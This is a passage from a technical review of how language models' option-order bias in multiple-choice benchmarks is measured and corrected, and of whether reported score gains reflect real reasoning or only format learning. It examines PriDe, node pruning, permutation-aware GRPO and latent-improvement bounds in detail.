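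That preference also contains no information about the subject, since it is only one number per letter. Zheng and colleagues found that an estimate from one subject area reduced the bias in others. Accuracy sometimes fell slightly when they applied an estimate to a very different area, for example from humanities questions to the science questions in ARC.

Most of the product's effect looks like stabilisation. About 39% of the questions that stopped flipping settled on a wrong option. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already chosen that option most often across the orderings. In 38% of them, the model had switched only between wrong options across all the cyclic orderings.

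The numbers in the table fit this account. The flip rate fell by 15 points and the share of stable-wrong questions rose by 6.2, so the share of stable-correct questions must have risen by the other 8.8. Accuracy rose by much less than 8.8 points because the model had already answered many of the newly stable-correct questions correctly in some orderings, and it no longer answered the newly stable-wrong ones correctly in any. If accuracy on all other questions stayed the same, accuracy on the questions that stopped flipping rose from about 44% to 61% across orderings.

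Some of the product's gain may be recovery. The count of earlier choices covers only the questions that settled wrongly, so we don't know how often the correct option had been the most frequent choice on the rest of the questions. The radiator example shows that the correct option may never have been chosen. Zheng and colleagues saw large changes of this sort when they averaged the probabilities over cyclic orderings. Averaging overturned even confident answers and promoted the model's lowest-ranked option more often than PriDe did.

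This complicates the test for a reasoning gain. A model can answer a question wrong under every ordering of the options and later get it right without any new reasoning, because its probabilities already held evidence for the right option. To show that a model could not solve a question before, a tester should also check how much probability the model gave the right option then.

### Whether unchanged weights rule out better reasoning

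Neither method changes the model's weights, so neither adds new facts to the network. That doesn't rule out better reasoning, because a model can solve more questions if it gets more computation to work with. Step-by-step prompting also leaves the weights alone, yet it made GPT-4.1 mini more accurate in Hanna and Feng's experiment.

PriDe adds almost no computation. Outside the sample it uses to estimate the model's bias, it runs each question through the network once and divides the answer probabilities by fixed numbers, so an accuracy gain on those questions can't come from the model doing more computation on them.

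Aggregation is different because it uses two, four or 24 passes per question. Zheng and colleagues liken averaging over orderings to combining several expert models, each given the options in a different order. Such a combination can be more accurate than a single model for reasons unrelated to order.

Suppose a model samples its solutions with some randomness and gets a certain question right 60% of the time. A majority vote over three attempts, all with the options in the same order, is right 64.8% of the time. For a question the model gets right 40% of the time, the vote lowers accuracy to 35.2% if the wrong attempts all agree. A vote over three orderings should therefore be compared with a vote over three attempts at one ordering, using the same rule to combine the answers. If both raise the score equally, the extra attempts explain the gain. If the vote over orderings does better, the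 difference could come from cancelling order effects.

For the open models in Ok and colleagues' comparison, this baseline of repeating the same question gains nothing. They read the answer from the letter probabilities, which are the same each time, and multiplying these by themselves leaves the same letter most probable. The 2.8 points must therefore come from the change of order. But another change to the prompt might have worked as well. A stronger baseline would keep the order fixed and vary the wording of the instructions or the worked examples, and their comparison doesn't include one.

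Repetition matters more for models whose answers vary at random. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra changed their answers about as often without reordering as with it, so a vote across orderings would probably have little advantage over a vote across repeated attempts.

Even where the extra computation helps, the reversal product can only combine two immediate answers. Each pass has to produce a letter straight away, and neither can use the other's result. On the latch question, step-by-step reasoning could instead work out what each combination of inputs does and then compare them.

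Set-Based Prompting, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes how the network encodes positions and which parts of the prompt can influence each other, so that the network processes the options side by side instead of in sequence. The output is then identical for every order of the options, so the flip rate is zero, but accuracy stays close to the ordinary model's average over orderings. Removing order effects completely is therefore not enough to raise a score, which suggests that the product's gain comes from combining two different readings of the question. This evidence isn't decisive, because the model never saw input in this form during training, which may lower its accuracy.

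### Pruning and an "I don't know" option

*Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options* (Choi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain from combining two changes, a relative improvement in accuracy of up to 24.9%. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose 13 points on ARC-Challenge, from 52.3% to 65.3%.

The first change, node pruning, does alter the weights. In the last step of a language model, a large matrix turns the internal state (a long list of numbers) into a score for every token. Choi and colleagues shuffled the options of 32 questions and recorded the internal state each time. They subtracted the average state when the model answered correctly from the average state when it answered incorrectly, and treated the difference as the direction of the bias. They then set to zero the rows of the matrix that interact most strongly with this direction. For Llama-3,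 this meant 32 rows, or about 0.05% of the weights.

The second change adds "I don't know" to the list of options. The scoring program ignores this option and takes the most probable of the original letters, so the model can't abstain. Pruning alone raised Llama-3's accuracy to 56.7%, the extra option alone to 60.7%, and both together to 65.3%. Eight runs with shuffled options gave a similar average gain, so the result doesn't depend on one particular ordering.

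All these scores came from first-token probabilities. In another experiment, Choi and colleagues let the models write out their answers and matched each answer to the most similar option. The table compares the results on ARC-Challenge.

| Model | First token, unchanged | First token, pruning and extra option | Written answer, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52.3% | 65.3% | 65.7% |
| Bloomz-7B | 43.9% | 48.8% | 41.9% |
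| Mistral-7B | 67.4% | 69.5% | 55.2% |

The unchanged Llama-3 scored slightly higher when it answered in writing than the corrected one did when its answers were read from first-token probabilities. The same was true on the paper's other two main tests, MMLU-Redux (a corrected selection of MMLU questions) and CommonsenseQA. Similar totals don't prove that both got the same questions right, but the simplest explanation is that the correction recovered right answers that Llama-3 could already give in writing but its first-token probabilities missed.

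This explanation doesn't cover the other two models, which scored lower on ARC-Challenge when they wrote their answers. Their gains of 4.9 and 2.1 points are also much smaller.

Choi and colleagues added "I don't know" as an option because they expected that giving the model a way to signal uncertainty would reduce the bias. Their variations suggest the wording matters less than that reasoning implies. With "I know the answer" as the extra option, Llama-3 still scored 63.4% on ARC-Challenge, and with four copies of "I don't know" it scored 72.4%. Neither change adds any scientific information, so the extra options probably affect how the model uses the answer letters.

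Exactly how they do this is unclear. Llama-3 favours D, and an extra option at the end means D is no longer last. But putting "I don't know" first also helped (67.9%), even though a real option was then last. The effect also depends on the model. Adding "I know the answer" lowered Mistral's accuracy from 67.4% to 11.4%, far below what guessing would give.

The case for pruning has a different weakness. The procedure uses the answer key to find whatever separates wrong answers from right ones, which may include more than a preference for certain letters. Choi and colleagues varied the number of rows they removed but didn't test removing random rows, so it isn't certain that the chosen direction matters. One result does support their interpretation. The direction they computed on ARC-Challenge evened out Llama-3's letter choices on CommonsenseQA by 36%, compared with 22% for the direction computed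 on CommonsenseQA itself. A direction that transfers this well is unlikely to represent knowledge of either subject.

Pruning also made Llama-3 slightly worse at other tasks. With 32 rows removed, its accuracy at classifying sentiment fell from 22.0% to 20.6%, and the word overlap between its news summaries and reference summaries fell from 20.4 to 16.6 on a 100-point scale. Neither task tests reasoning directly, but a general improvement should not have lowered both scores. A more direct test would be to ask the model free-response questions on the same science topics before and after pruning.

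## Training models to ignore option order

The corrections so far adjust a model's answers or, in the case of pruning, set a few weights to zero. Another approach is to train the model to choose the same answer whatever order the options are in. This training can also teach the model the subject and the expected form of the answer, so a higher score afterwards is harder to explain than one from PriDe.

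Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, trained three open models this way. (They are a different group from Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, who proposed PriDe.) They reported less bias and higher scores. Their tests of partial versions of the method show which parts produced most of the score gain.

### Putting all the orderings in one group

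The method extends GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own replies. In GRPO, the model answers the same prompt several times, here eight. A right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, with small adjustments for length and format. The training program then compares each reply with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

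Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight replies earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Suppose a model always answers A, including in all eight attempts at each ordering of the radiator question. When "heat" is option A, all eight replies are right, and in every other ordering all eight are wrong. Ordinary GRPO treats each ordering as a separate prompt, so the rewards never differ within a group and training doesn't correct the habit.

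Permutation-aware GRPO puts the replies to all the orderings into one group. For a four-option question, it uses the four cyclic orderings and the reverse of the published one, with eight replies to each, for a total of 40. The correct answer, "Heat", is at A in one of the five orderings, so if the model always answers A, eight replies get +1 and 32 get −1. The average is −0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.8, which gives the right replies an advantage of +2 and the wrong ones −0.5. Training now pushes the model away from answering A where A is wrong.

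The method also adds a reward for agreement. The training program counts how many of the 40 replies chose each option, identifying options by their text. Replies with the most common option earn another +1, and all others get −1. If two options tie for most common, every reply gets −1.

### When the most common answer is wrong

The agreement reward doesn't use the answer key, so it can favour a wrong option. The correctness reward pulls the other way. By default the two have equal weight, which gives these totals before the small adjustments:

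| | Most common option | Any other option |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +2 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | −2 |

A right answer earns the most reward when it is also the most common one. When a wrong option is the most common, it earns as much as the right one, because the rewards for being correct and for being the most common are equal.

This happens in the radiator example. Across the five orderings, the option at A is "electrical" twice and "heat", "light" and "solar" once each, so "electrical" is the most common choice. "Electrical" and "heat" score 0, while "light" and "solar" score −2. The average is −0.8, so "electrical" and "heat" each get an advantage of about +0.8. Training would reinforce each "electrical" reply as strongly as each "heat" reply, and there are twice as many "electrical" replies.

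The effect is worse on questions the model never gets right. Suppose it switches between two wrong options. Ordinary GRPO gives every reply −1, so the question doesn't affect training. With the agreement reward, the more common wrong option earns 0 and the other −2, so training pushes the model towards a stable-wrong answer. Such questions may well have been in the training set, because Zheng, Yuan and colleagues kept only questions on which the untrained Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer when the options were reordered.

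A smaller weight on agreement would give the right answer the higher score. With half the weight, a right but uncommon answer scores 0.5 and a wrong but common one scores −0.5. With double the weight, the wrong answer scores higher. In practice, the weight made little difference. Doubling it lowered Llama's accuracy from 89.3% to 88.7% on ARC-Challenge and from 67.9% to 66.4% on TinyMMLU, a 100-question selection from MMLU. Wrong majorities were probably too rare in training to lower accuracy much on these tests.

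Stable wrong answers may have mattered more in tests where the model reads two responses and picks the better one. The paper reports consistency, which is how often the model makes the same choice in both orders, and how often it is right in both. The difference between the two is the stable-wrong share, or how often the model picks the wrong response in both orders. On RewardBench, Llama's consistency was 76.9% after ordinary GRPO and 82.7% after the order-aware version, but the share right in both orders rose only from 61.5% to 62.3%. Of the 5.8 points of additional consistency, 5.0 were agreement on the wrong response. On MT-Bench, a similar test, 6.3 of the 7.4 additional points were agreement on the right one.

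### Dividing the gain

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues ran every question on four-option tests in all 24 orderings of its options. For these tests, consistency is the share of orderings in which the model chose its most common option for that question. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's results in percent.

| | ARC accuracy | ARC consistency | TinyMMLU accuracy | TinyMMLU consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
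| Untrained, answering directly | 73.0 | 82.5 | 54.2 | 68.9 |
| Untrained, reasoning step by step | 84.6 | 84.2 | 62.4 | 74.3 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 89.0 | 92.1 | 67.3 | 77.9 |
| With agreement reward only | 87.8 | 92.3 | 67.1 | 78.8 |
| With whole-group advantage only | 89.7 | 92.3 | 67.5 | 79.4 |
| With both | 89.3 | 92.9 | 67.9 | 81.9 |

The model with both changes scored 16.3 points higher on ARC than the untrained model answering directly, and ordinary GRPO accounts for 16.0 of those points. On TinyMMLU, ordinary GRPO accounts for 13.1 of the 13.7 points gained. The order-aware parts therefore added very little accuracy, but they contributed 4.0 points of the 13.0-point gain in consistency on TinyMMLU.

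Even ordinary GRPO gets too much credit in this comparison. The trained model reasoned before answering, while the untrained one replied directly. Letting the untrained model reason was enough to gain 11.6 points on ARC and 8.2 on TinyMMLU. If the ordinary GRPO model was also reasoning, as its sample replies suggest, training added only 4.4 and 4.9 points, and the order-aware parts another 0.3 and 0.6. (One of the ARC figures for the untrained model with reasoning must be slightly off, because accuracy can't exceed consistency under the paper's definitions.)

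The ordinary GRPO model had also trained on shuffled questions, so the comparison measures the value of linking the orderings to each other, not of seeing them. Some of ordinary GRPO's gain in consistency may come from the shuffling, and some of its gain in accuracy may be format learning. A version trained only on the published order would help separate these effects.

The order-aware parts mattered more for Llama on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy was 27.3% before training, 29.5% after ordinary GRPO and 32.1% with both changes. But guessing gives 25%, so Llama could hardly do these questions. The much stronger Qwen3-32B went from 40.4% to 53.2% with ordinary GRPO and to 54.1% with both changes, so most of its gain came from ordinary GRPO, as Llama's did on ARC.

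One result seems to contradict this. On TinyMMLU, ordinary GRPO apparently lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 67.4% to 56.6%, while the order-aware version raised it to 73.2%. The 56.6% can't be right if the other figures for the model trained with ordinary GRPO are. Its consistency was 83.7%, and its most common option was wrong on 24% of the questions. Even if it chose those wrong options in every ordering, its accuracy would be at least 59.7%.

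### Moving only the letters or only the positions

In every training ordering, the letters ran from A at the top to D at the bottom, so a text that moved also changed its letter. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues then tested the trained Llama on two layouts that change a text's position or its letter, but not both. In the label-only test, the texts stay in place and the letters move, so a list might run B, C, D, A. In the order-only test, each text keeps its letter as it moves. The results are in percent.

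| | Both move, as in training | Only letters move | Only positions move |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceBench consistency | 87.2 | 62.8 | 66.9 |
| PreferenceBench accuracy | 86.2 | 74.9 | 74.2 |
| MT-Bench consistency | 88.0 | 92.2 | 85.1 |
| ARC consistency | 92.9 | 95.6 | 91.9 |
| ARC accuracy | 89.3 | 80.7 | 80.9 |

The drop in consistency on PreferenceBench, which also has two responses to compare, suggests that the model learned to ignore only the rearrangements it saw in training. For example, it could have learned to write A if the first response is better and B if the second is better. This rule depends on the responses' content and works on every training prompt, but it gives the wrong letter when the first response is labelled B.

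The results were different on MT-Bench and ARC, which used layouts unfamiliar to the model. Its consistency stayed about the same on both, but its accuracy on ARC fell by more than eight points. The paper doesn't explain the drop.

Showing that the training caused the gap on PreferenceBench would require the same tests on the untrained model, which may also be less consistent when a list starts with B. When letters and positions moved together, untrained Llama with step-by-step reasoning had a consistency of 61.3%, close to the trained model's consistency on the unfamiliar layouts. If the untrained model also scored about 61% on those layouts, the training would have helped almost only with the rearrangements it included. If the untrained model scored 40%, the layouts would be harder, and much of the benefit would have carried over. Also testing the ordinary GRPO model would show whether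 the order-aware parts made a difference.

The paper's appendix doesn't include this baseline, but it does repeat the standard test with reworded instructions. The trained model's RStd on PreferenceBench rose only from 4.8 to 5.5 points, compared with 38.6 for the untrained model, so the improvement doesn't depend on the exact wording. However, the new instructions also told the model to disregard order and labels, and the test still didn't vary letters and positions separately.

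All seven benchmarks in the paper offer the model options to choose from. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues didn't test free response, and they note that their method would be hard to extend to it because it's harder to tell whether two long answers agree. So we don't know whether the trained model can answer more ARC questions than it could before training when it doesn't see the options.

### Training without an answer key

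Permutation-aware GRPO at least rewards correct answers. Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, trained models on a measure of bias alone, with no answer key. For each option, they compute how much its probability varies across the orderings:

bias on a question = average over the options of (variance of the option's probability across orderings)

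Suppose a question has two options, and "heat" gets a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.2 in the other. The mean is 0.55 and the variance is 0.1225. The variance is zero if "heat" gets the same probability in both orders, whether that is 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. Variance therefore can't distinguish a model that is steadily right from one that is steadily wrong or undecided. Guda and colleagues added a penalty for spreading probability evenly, which is meant to exclude the undecided model, but nothing in the training excludes the steadily wrong one.

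They trained a very small set of added weights and left the original network unchanged. The table shows four results for Llama-3.2-3B, before and after training. QASC is a school science test with eight options per question, MedMCQA consists of medical entrance exam questions, and TeleQnA is about telecommunications. The flip rate here compares only the published option order with its reverse.

| Trained on | Tested on | Bias measure | Flip rate | Accuracy |
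|---|---|---|---|---|
| QASC | QASC | 0.0046 → 0.0026 | 65.4% → 12.6% | 48.9% → 95.1% |
| MedMCQA | MedMCQA | 0.0167 → 0.0000 | 81.3% → 21.2% | 37.0% → 32.1% |
| TeleQnA | TeleQnA | 0.0053 → 0.0002 | 55.7% → 33.1% | 45.4% → 38.3% |
| TeleQnA | QASC | 0.0046 → 0.0012 | 65.4% → 99.5% | 48.9% → 13.7% |

The model gained 46 points on QASC without seeing a correct answer during training, so the training most likely recovered ability that the model already had but that option-order bias had hidden. PriDe raised accuracy on the same test to 87.2%, about five sixths of that gain, without teaching the model anything. Training may have done better because it can correct preferences that differ between questions, while PriDe removes only the average preference.

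Training the model to answer consistently across option orders made it much more consistent on MedMCQA and TeleQnA but less accurate, which is a simple form of metric overfitting.

When the model trained on TeleQnA took the QASC test, the bias measure fell by about three quarters, even though almost every answer changed when the options were reordered. Accuracy was close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. This could happen if the model spread its probability almost evenly over the eight options and a slight preference for one letter decided the answer. A model that put all its probability on one letter would also change its answer every time, but its bias measure would be about 0.11, roughly 90 times higher. The penalty for even probabilities evidently didn't prevent a near-even spread on a test the model hadn't trained on.

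Guda and colleagues nevertheless say their method transfers well. They report in their summary that training Llama on TeleQnA raised its accuracy on the other tests by 28% on average, but in their detailed results its accuracy fell on all three. Some of their other figures also conflict. Phi-2's accuracy on QASC before training is 63.0% in one table and 15.8% in another, so the large transfer gains they report for that model are hard to interpret.

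### Training with two options or ten

Training can also create letter preferences. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) took ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and randomly removed wrong options to make versions with two, four, six and eight. They used reinforcement learning to train separate models on each version, including the original, and tested the models on all five.

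They also checked which letters the models chose on the ten-option test, with the correct answers spread evenly over A to J. After training with two options, the two models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, favoured A and B more than they had before training. After training with ten options, both models chose the letters almost evenly. In two-option training, the right answer is always A or B, so a model is never trained to choose the other letters.

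Accuracy also depended on whether the number of options in training matched the number in the test. The table gives the results for the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

| | Two-option test | Ten-option test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 81.9% | 62.6% |
| Trained with two options | 86.1% | 62.9% |
| Trained with ten options | 83.8% | 67.9% |

Training with two options added 4.3 points on the two-option test but only 0.3 on the ten-option test, which uses the same questions. This suggests that the model mostly became better at choosing between two answers. Someone who saw only the two-option result might conclude instead that it had become better at the subjects.

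Another possibility is that two-option training works less well because a model can guess right half the time and be rewarded for bad reasoning. Guo and colleagues had another model judge a sample of replies, with humans checking its verdicts. The share with a right answer but faulty reasoning was 24.1% with two options and 9.5% with ten. Such guesses could explain why two-option training helped so little on the ten-option test. But they can't explain why ten-option training, with its more reliable rewards, did worse on the two-option test, whereas format learning can explain both results.

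A further experiment supports format learning. Guo and colleagues had the model write eight more wrong options for each two-option question, then trained it on the expanded questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.1% on the ten-option test, compared with 52.4% after plain two-option training and 58.6% after training on the original ten options. Qwen2-7B scored 50.7%, slightly above the 50.1% it reached after training on the original ten. Options written by stronger models helped about as much as the model's own, so the benefit probably didn't come from new knowledge in the options. The extra options would still have made lucky guesses rarer, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

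Mixing the versions largely avoids the problem. Llama-3.1-8B trained on an equal mixture of all five versions averaged 66.0% across the five tests, almost the same as the best model trained on a single number of options (66.1%).

### Training in several formats

A model that can overfit to the number of options can also overfit to having options at all. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* by rewriting 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. Each question had three wordings per format, and a format counted as solved if the model got at least two of them right. They kept a fifth of the questions for testing, so no test question appeared in training in any form.

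They trained three versions of GLM4-9B on correct answers, without reinforcement learning. They trained the first only on multiple-choice questions. For the second, they used all the questions in multiple-choice form and 30% of them in the other formats too, with the same total number of training examples. For the third, they used every question in all four formats, which took about twice as many examples.

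| | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill in the blank | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% |
| 30% in all formats | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% |
| Everything in all formats | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% |

Multiple-choice training raised the multiple-choice score by 5.5 points, but the score on open versions of the same questions didn't change, and the fill-in-the-blank score fell by about two points. A reasoning gain should have raised the open-question score too, so the 5.5 points more likely came from some mixture of recovery, format learning and option exploitation.

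Training in all four formats raised all four scores, and Liu and colleagues conclude that training on varied formats makes a model's knowledge easier to access. Their results fit this, but they tested the model only in formats it had trained on, so it could instead have learned each format separately. The large gain on true/false questions is especially hard to attribute to knowledge, because guessing would get half of them right.

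Liu and colleagues also tested the models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks not used in training. Training in all four formats raised accuracy on its open questions by 1.2 points, from 23.4% to 24.6%, compared with a gain of 7.6 points on their own test set. The model trained only on multiple choice gained 1.7 points on the multiple-choice tasks and lost 1.1 on the open ones. These differences are small and reported without error margins, but they match the earlier results in direction.

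BIG-Bench Hard contains new questions in formats the model had already practised, so the only evidence on unpractised formats comes from the version trained on multiple choice alone, whose gain didn't carry over to open or fill-in-the-blank questions. Testing whether training on several formats carries over better would require leaving a format out, for example by training on multiple-choice, true/false and fill-in-the-blank questions and testing on open ones.

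## Learning the answer format or learning the subject

Liu and colleagues had open versions of their multiple-choice questions, so they could tell that multiple-choice training had taught their model little about the subjects. Most benchmarks come in only one format, but researchers can do an easier check by scoring the same replies twice. *Strict accuracy* counts a reply as correct only if it gives the right answer in the required form, while *lenient accuracy* accepts the right answer in any form. If training raises strict accuracy but not lenient accuracy, the model has learned how to present answers it could already find.

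Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, give an example from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. A small model correctly worked out that the answer to a problem about DVDs was 7, but didn't put it inside the required answer tags. After reinforcement learning, it wrote essentially the same arithmetic and added the tags. Strict marking gives the model a point only after training, while lenient marking gives it a point both times.

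The same thing happens with multiple choice, where replies without a usable answer accounted for most of Claude Haiku's apparent gain from reasoning.

### Formatting features in a small maths model

Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO for 600 steps. The model earned a reward only if its answer was correct and inside the required tags or box. They measured strict accuracy, lenient accuracy and the tag rate, which is the share of replies with a properly marked answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

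They also used a sparse autoencoder to look for what had changed inside the network. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few *features* from a list of thousands. Researchers work out what a feature represents by checking which words and symbols activate it most.

Du and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on internal states from the untrained model and all the later versions together, a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. This let them follow each of 12,288 features through the whole run. With a new autoencoder for each stage of training, the features would be numbered differently each time, so nobody could compare them.

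Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew more active responded to arithmetic signs, markers around formulas, and breaks between paragraphs and steps. Those that grew less active responded to connecting text and to the objects and units in the problem. About 86% of the total increase came in the first 50 steps.

To test whether these features caused the higher score, Du and colleagues added the strengthened ones to the untrained model's internal state as it wrote its answers, a technique called steering. The weights stayed the same. They tried four strengths:

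| | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Steering, strength 5 | 7.5% | 25.0% | 31.7% |
| Steering, strength 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Steering, strength 15 | 11.7% | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Steering, strength 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

At its best strength, steering raised strict accuracy slightly more than training did. According to the paper's summary, steering recovers around 80% of the gain from training, which doesn't match this result.

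The paper doesn't state how many problems this test used, but its confidence intervals correspond to 120. If so, under strict marking the untrained model got 6 problems right, the steered model 23 and the trained model 21. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Under lenient marking, the counts were 33, 40 and 37, so close that there may have been no improvement in mathematics. The steered model also has a small advantage because the table shows its best result from four steering strengths, though steering in random directions didn't produce the same peak.

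A separate experiment suggests that the formatting features don't do the arithmetic. Du and colleagues found another group of features that were active during calculations. When they removed this group from the trained model, its lenient accuracy on GSM8K fell from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing the formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point. Adding the arithmetic features to the untrained model recovered about 6 of the 34 points that training had added in that test. Steering could therefore reproduce the improvement in format but not most of the improvement in calculation.

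The format also carried over to other problems better than the mathematics did. A model trained on GSM8K gained 13 points of strict accuracy on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, but only 3 points of lenient accuracy. The same kinds of formatting features grew in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but tests of whether they caused the gains were inconclusive at those sizes.

### Longer training and worked examples

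The first run's scores had levelled off because its learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had shrunk on schedule. Du and colleagues restarted from that point and trained for another 2,000 steps at a constant rate. Strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 40.8%, lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, and the tag rate from 10.8% to 98.3%. The tag rate had already passed 50% in the first run, so the starting figures appear to be the untrained model's, and the gains probably cover both stages of training.

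Du and colleagues call the lenient gain a modest but real improvement in reasoning. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. These percentages also fit a test of 120 problems, which would make the gain 13 problems. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −1 to 23 percentage points. Comparing the results problem by problem could narrow this interval.

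Lenient accuracy also depends partly on format. When a reply has no marked answer, the program takes its last number, so a model that finds the right answer and then mentions another number gets no point. Training it to stop after the answer would raise its lenient score without making it better at mathematics.

Du and colleagues also tested whether worked examples in the prompt could replace training. This test used a different marking procedure, so its scores aren't comparable with those above.

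| | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no examples | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Untrained, with examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Trained, no examples | 76.0% | 61.4% |
| Trained, with examples | 73.2% | 45.0% |

On GSM8K, training raised the model's score by 36 points, and showing the untrained model a few solved problems raised it by 35. A few examples can't have taught it that much arithmetic, so it must already have been able to solve most of these questions.

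On MATH-500, examples recovered only 9 of 25 points, so some of the remaining gain may be a real improvement. But the same examples lowered the trained model's score by 16 points. They seem to interfere with answering on this test, so the untrained model may be capable of more than 45.2%.

### A guaranteed minimum gain

Lenient marking only works if the marking program can find answers in badly formatted replies. In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) instead calculate the largest part of a gain that better formatting could explain. Their method picks practice problems similar to the test questions and trains a model on them with GRPO. It raised Qwen3-8B from 23.3% to 41.7% on AIME 2025, a maths competition, and from 49.1% to 58.4% on the hardest part of GPQA.

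Call a reply readable if the program can extract an answer from it. A reply earns a point only if it is readable and the model's reasoning reached the right answer, so:

accuracy = readable share × share of readable replies that are right

We don't know how many of the unreadable replies also reached the right answer. Hübotter and colleagues assume that readable replies are right at least as often as replies in general. This puts an upper limit on what the model could do before training:

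right before ≤ accuracy before ÷ readable share before

After training, every point stands for a right answer, and some unreadable replies may be right too:

right after ≥ accuracy after

Subtracting the first limit from the second gives the smallest possible gain, which they call a lower bound on *latent improvement*:

gain ≥ accuracy after − (accuracy before ÷ readable share before)

Suppose accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.55, and 60% of the replies before training were readable. Half of those readable replies were right, since 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.50. If the unreadable replies were right no more often than the readable ones, at most half of all replies were right before training. At least 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05 of the 0.25 rise is therefore real improvement. The other 0.20 could be format learning or real improvement.

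The formula also gives a quick check when a paper reports only accuracy before and after training. Format can explain the whole gain only if the readable share before training was no higher than the ratio of the first accuracy to the second. For Qwen3-8B, that limit is 56% on AIME 2025 and 84% on GPQA. Hübotter and colleagues report that the guaranteed gain was still substantial when averaged over their benchmarks.

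Their final scores are somewhat inflated, however, because they measured accuracy on the test questions every ten training steps, averaged neighbouring measurements, and reported the highest average. Any luck in that value also raises the guaranteed gain.

### When the guarantee fails

Whether the gain comes from learning the answer format or the subject depends on what the unreadable replies contained. In the example, 100 questions would give 60 readable replies before training, 30 of them right, and 40 unreadable ones. After training, at least 55 replies are right.

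| Right among the 40 unreadable replies | Right before training | Smallest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 38 | 17 |
| 20 | 50 | 5 |
| 32 | 62 | −7 |

The first row is likely if replies are unreadable because they hit the length limit. Hard questions tend to get long replies, so these replies would often have been wrong anyway. In that case, the improvement is larger than the guaranteed 5.

The last row could describe a model that gives a bare letter when it guesses but writes a full explanation, without a letter at the end, when it knows the subject. Its unreadable replies would then be correct more often than its readable ones. The formula would still give a guaranteed gain of 5 questions, even though the model might have become worse. Grading a random sample of the unreadable replies by hand would show whether this is happening.

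We can roughly test the assumption on the longer training run in Du and colleagues' experiment, using lenient accuracy as an estimate of the true share of right answers. Before training, about 13 of 120 replies had a marked answer, and 6 of those (46%) were right. Lenient accuracy was only 30%, so the assumption held. But the guaranteed gain is 40.8 − 46, or about −5 points, even though lenient accuracy rose by 11 points. When so few replies have a marked answer before training, the formula can miss a real gain, and a handful of replies can change the result.

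The program also has to be strict about what it counts as an answer. Suppose it takes the last number in any reply and so finds an "answer" in 90 of the 100 replies, still with only 30 right. The upper limit falls to 0.30 ÷ 0.90 = 0.33, and the guaranteed gain grows from 0.05 to 0.22. The model's replies are the same, but the program now counts many numbers that weren't meant as answers. Hübotter and colleagues avoid this in mathematics by accepting only boxed answers.

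The formula therefore can't be used with the multiple-choice scoring method that takes the least compute, in which a program picks the most probable letter or option text. This method always produces an answer, so the readable share is 100% and the formula counts the entire gain as real. That would include even llama-30B's gain from five worked examples, which was probably format learning. The readable share is informative only if the model writes out its answers.

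Even a valid guarantee covers only the form of the answer. A model that gets better at guessing from hints in the options also gets more answers right, and the formula counts those answers too.

### Whether the old model could already solve the question

A reasoning gain requires that the model couldn't solve the question before. One wrong answer doesn't establish that, because a model that samples its replies with some randomness may succeed on another attempt. Testers therefore ask the old model the same question many times and check whether it is ever right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

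pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with only a 5% chance per attempt will succeed at least once in 64 attempts 96% of the time.

Du and colleagues applied this test to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics. They took 29 GSM8K problems that the model answered correctly after reinforcement learning but had answered incorrectly before it when always choosing the most probable next token. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

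| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The old model solved all 29 problems at least once, so training only made correct solutions more likely. This fits recovery better than a reasoning gain, although a model that is reliably right is more useful than one that is right a quarter of the time.

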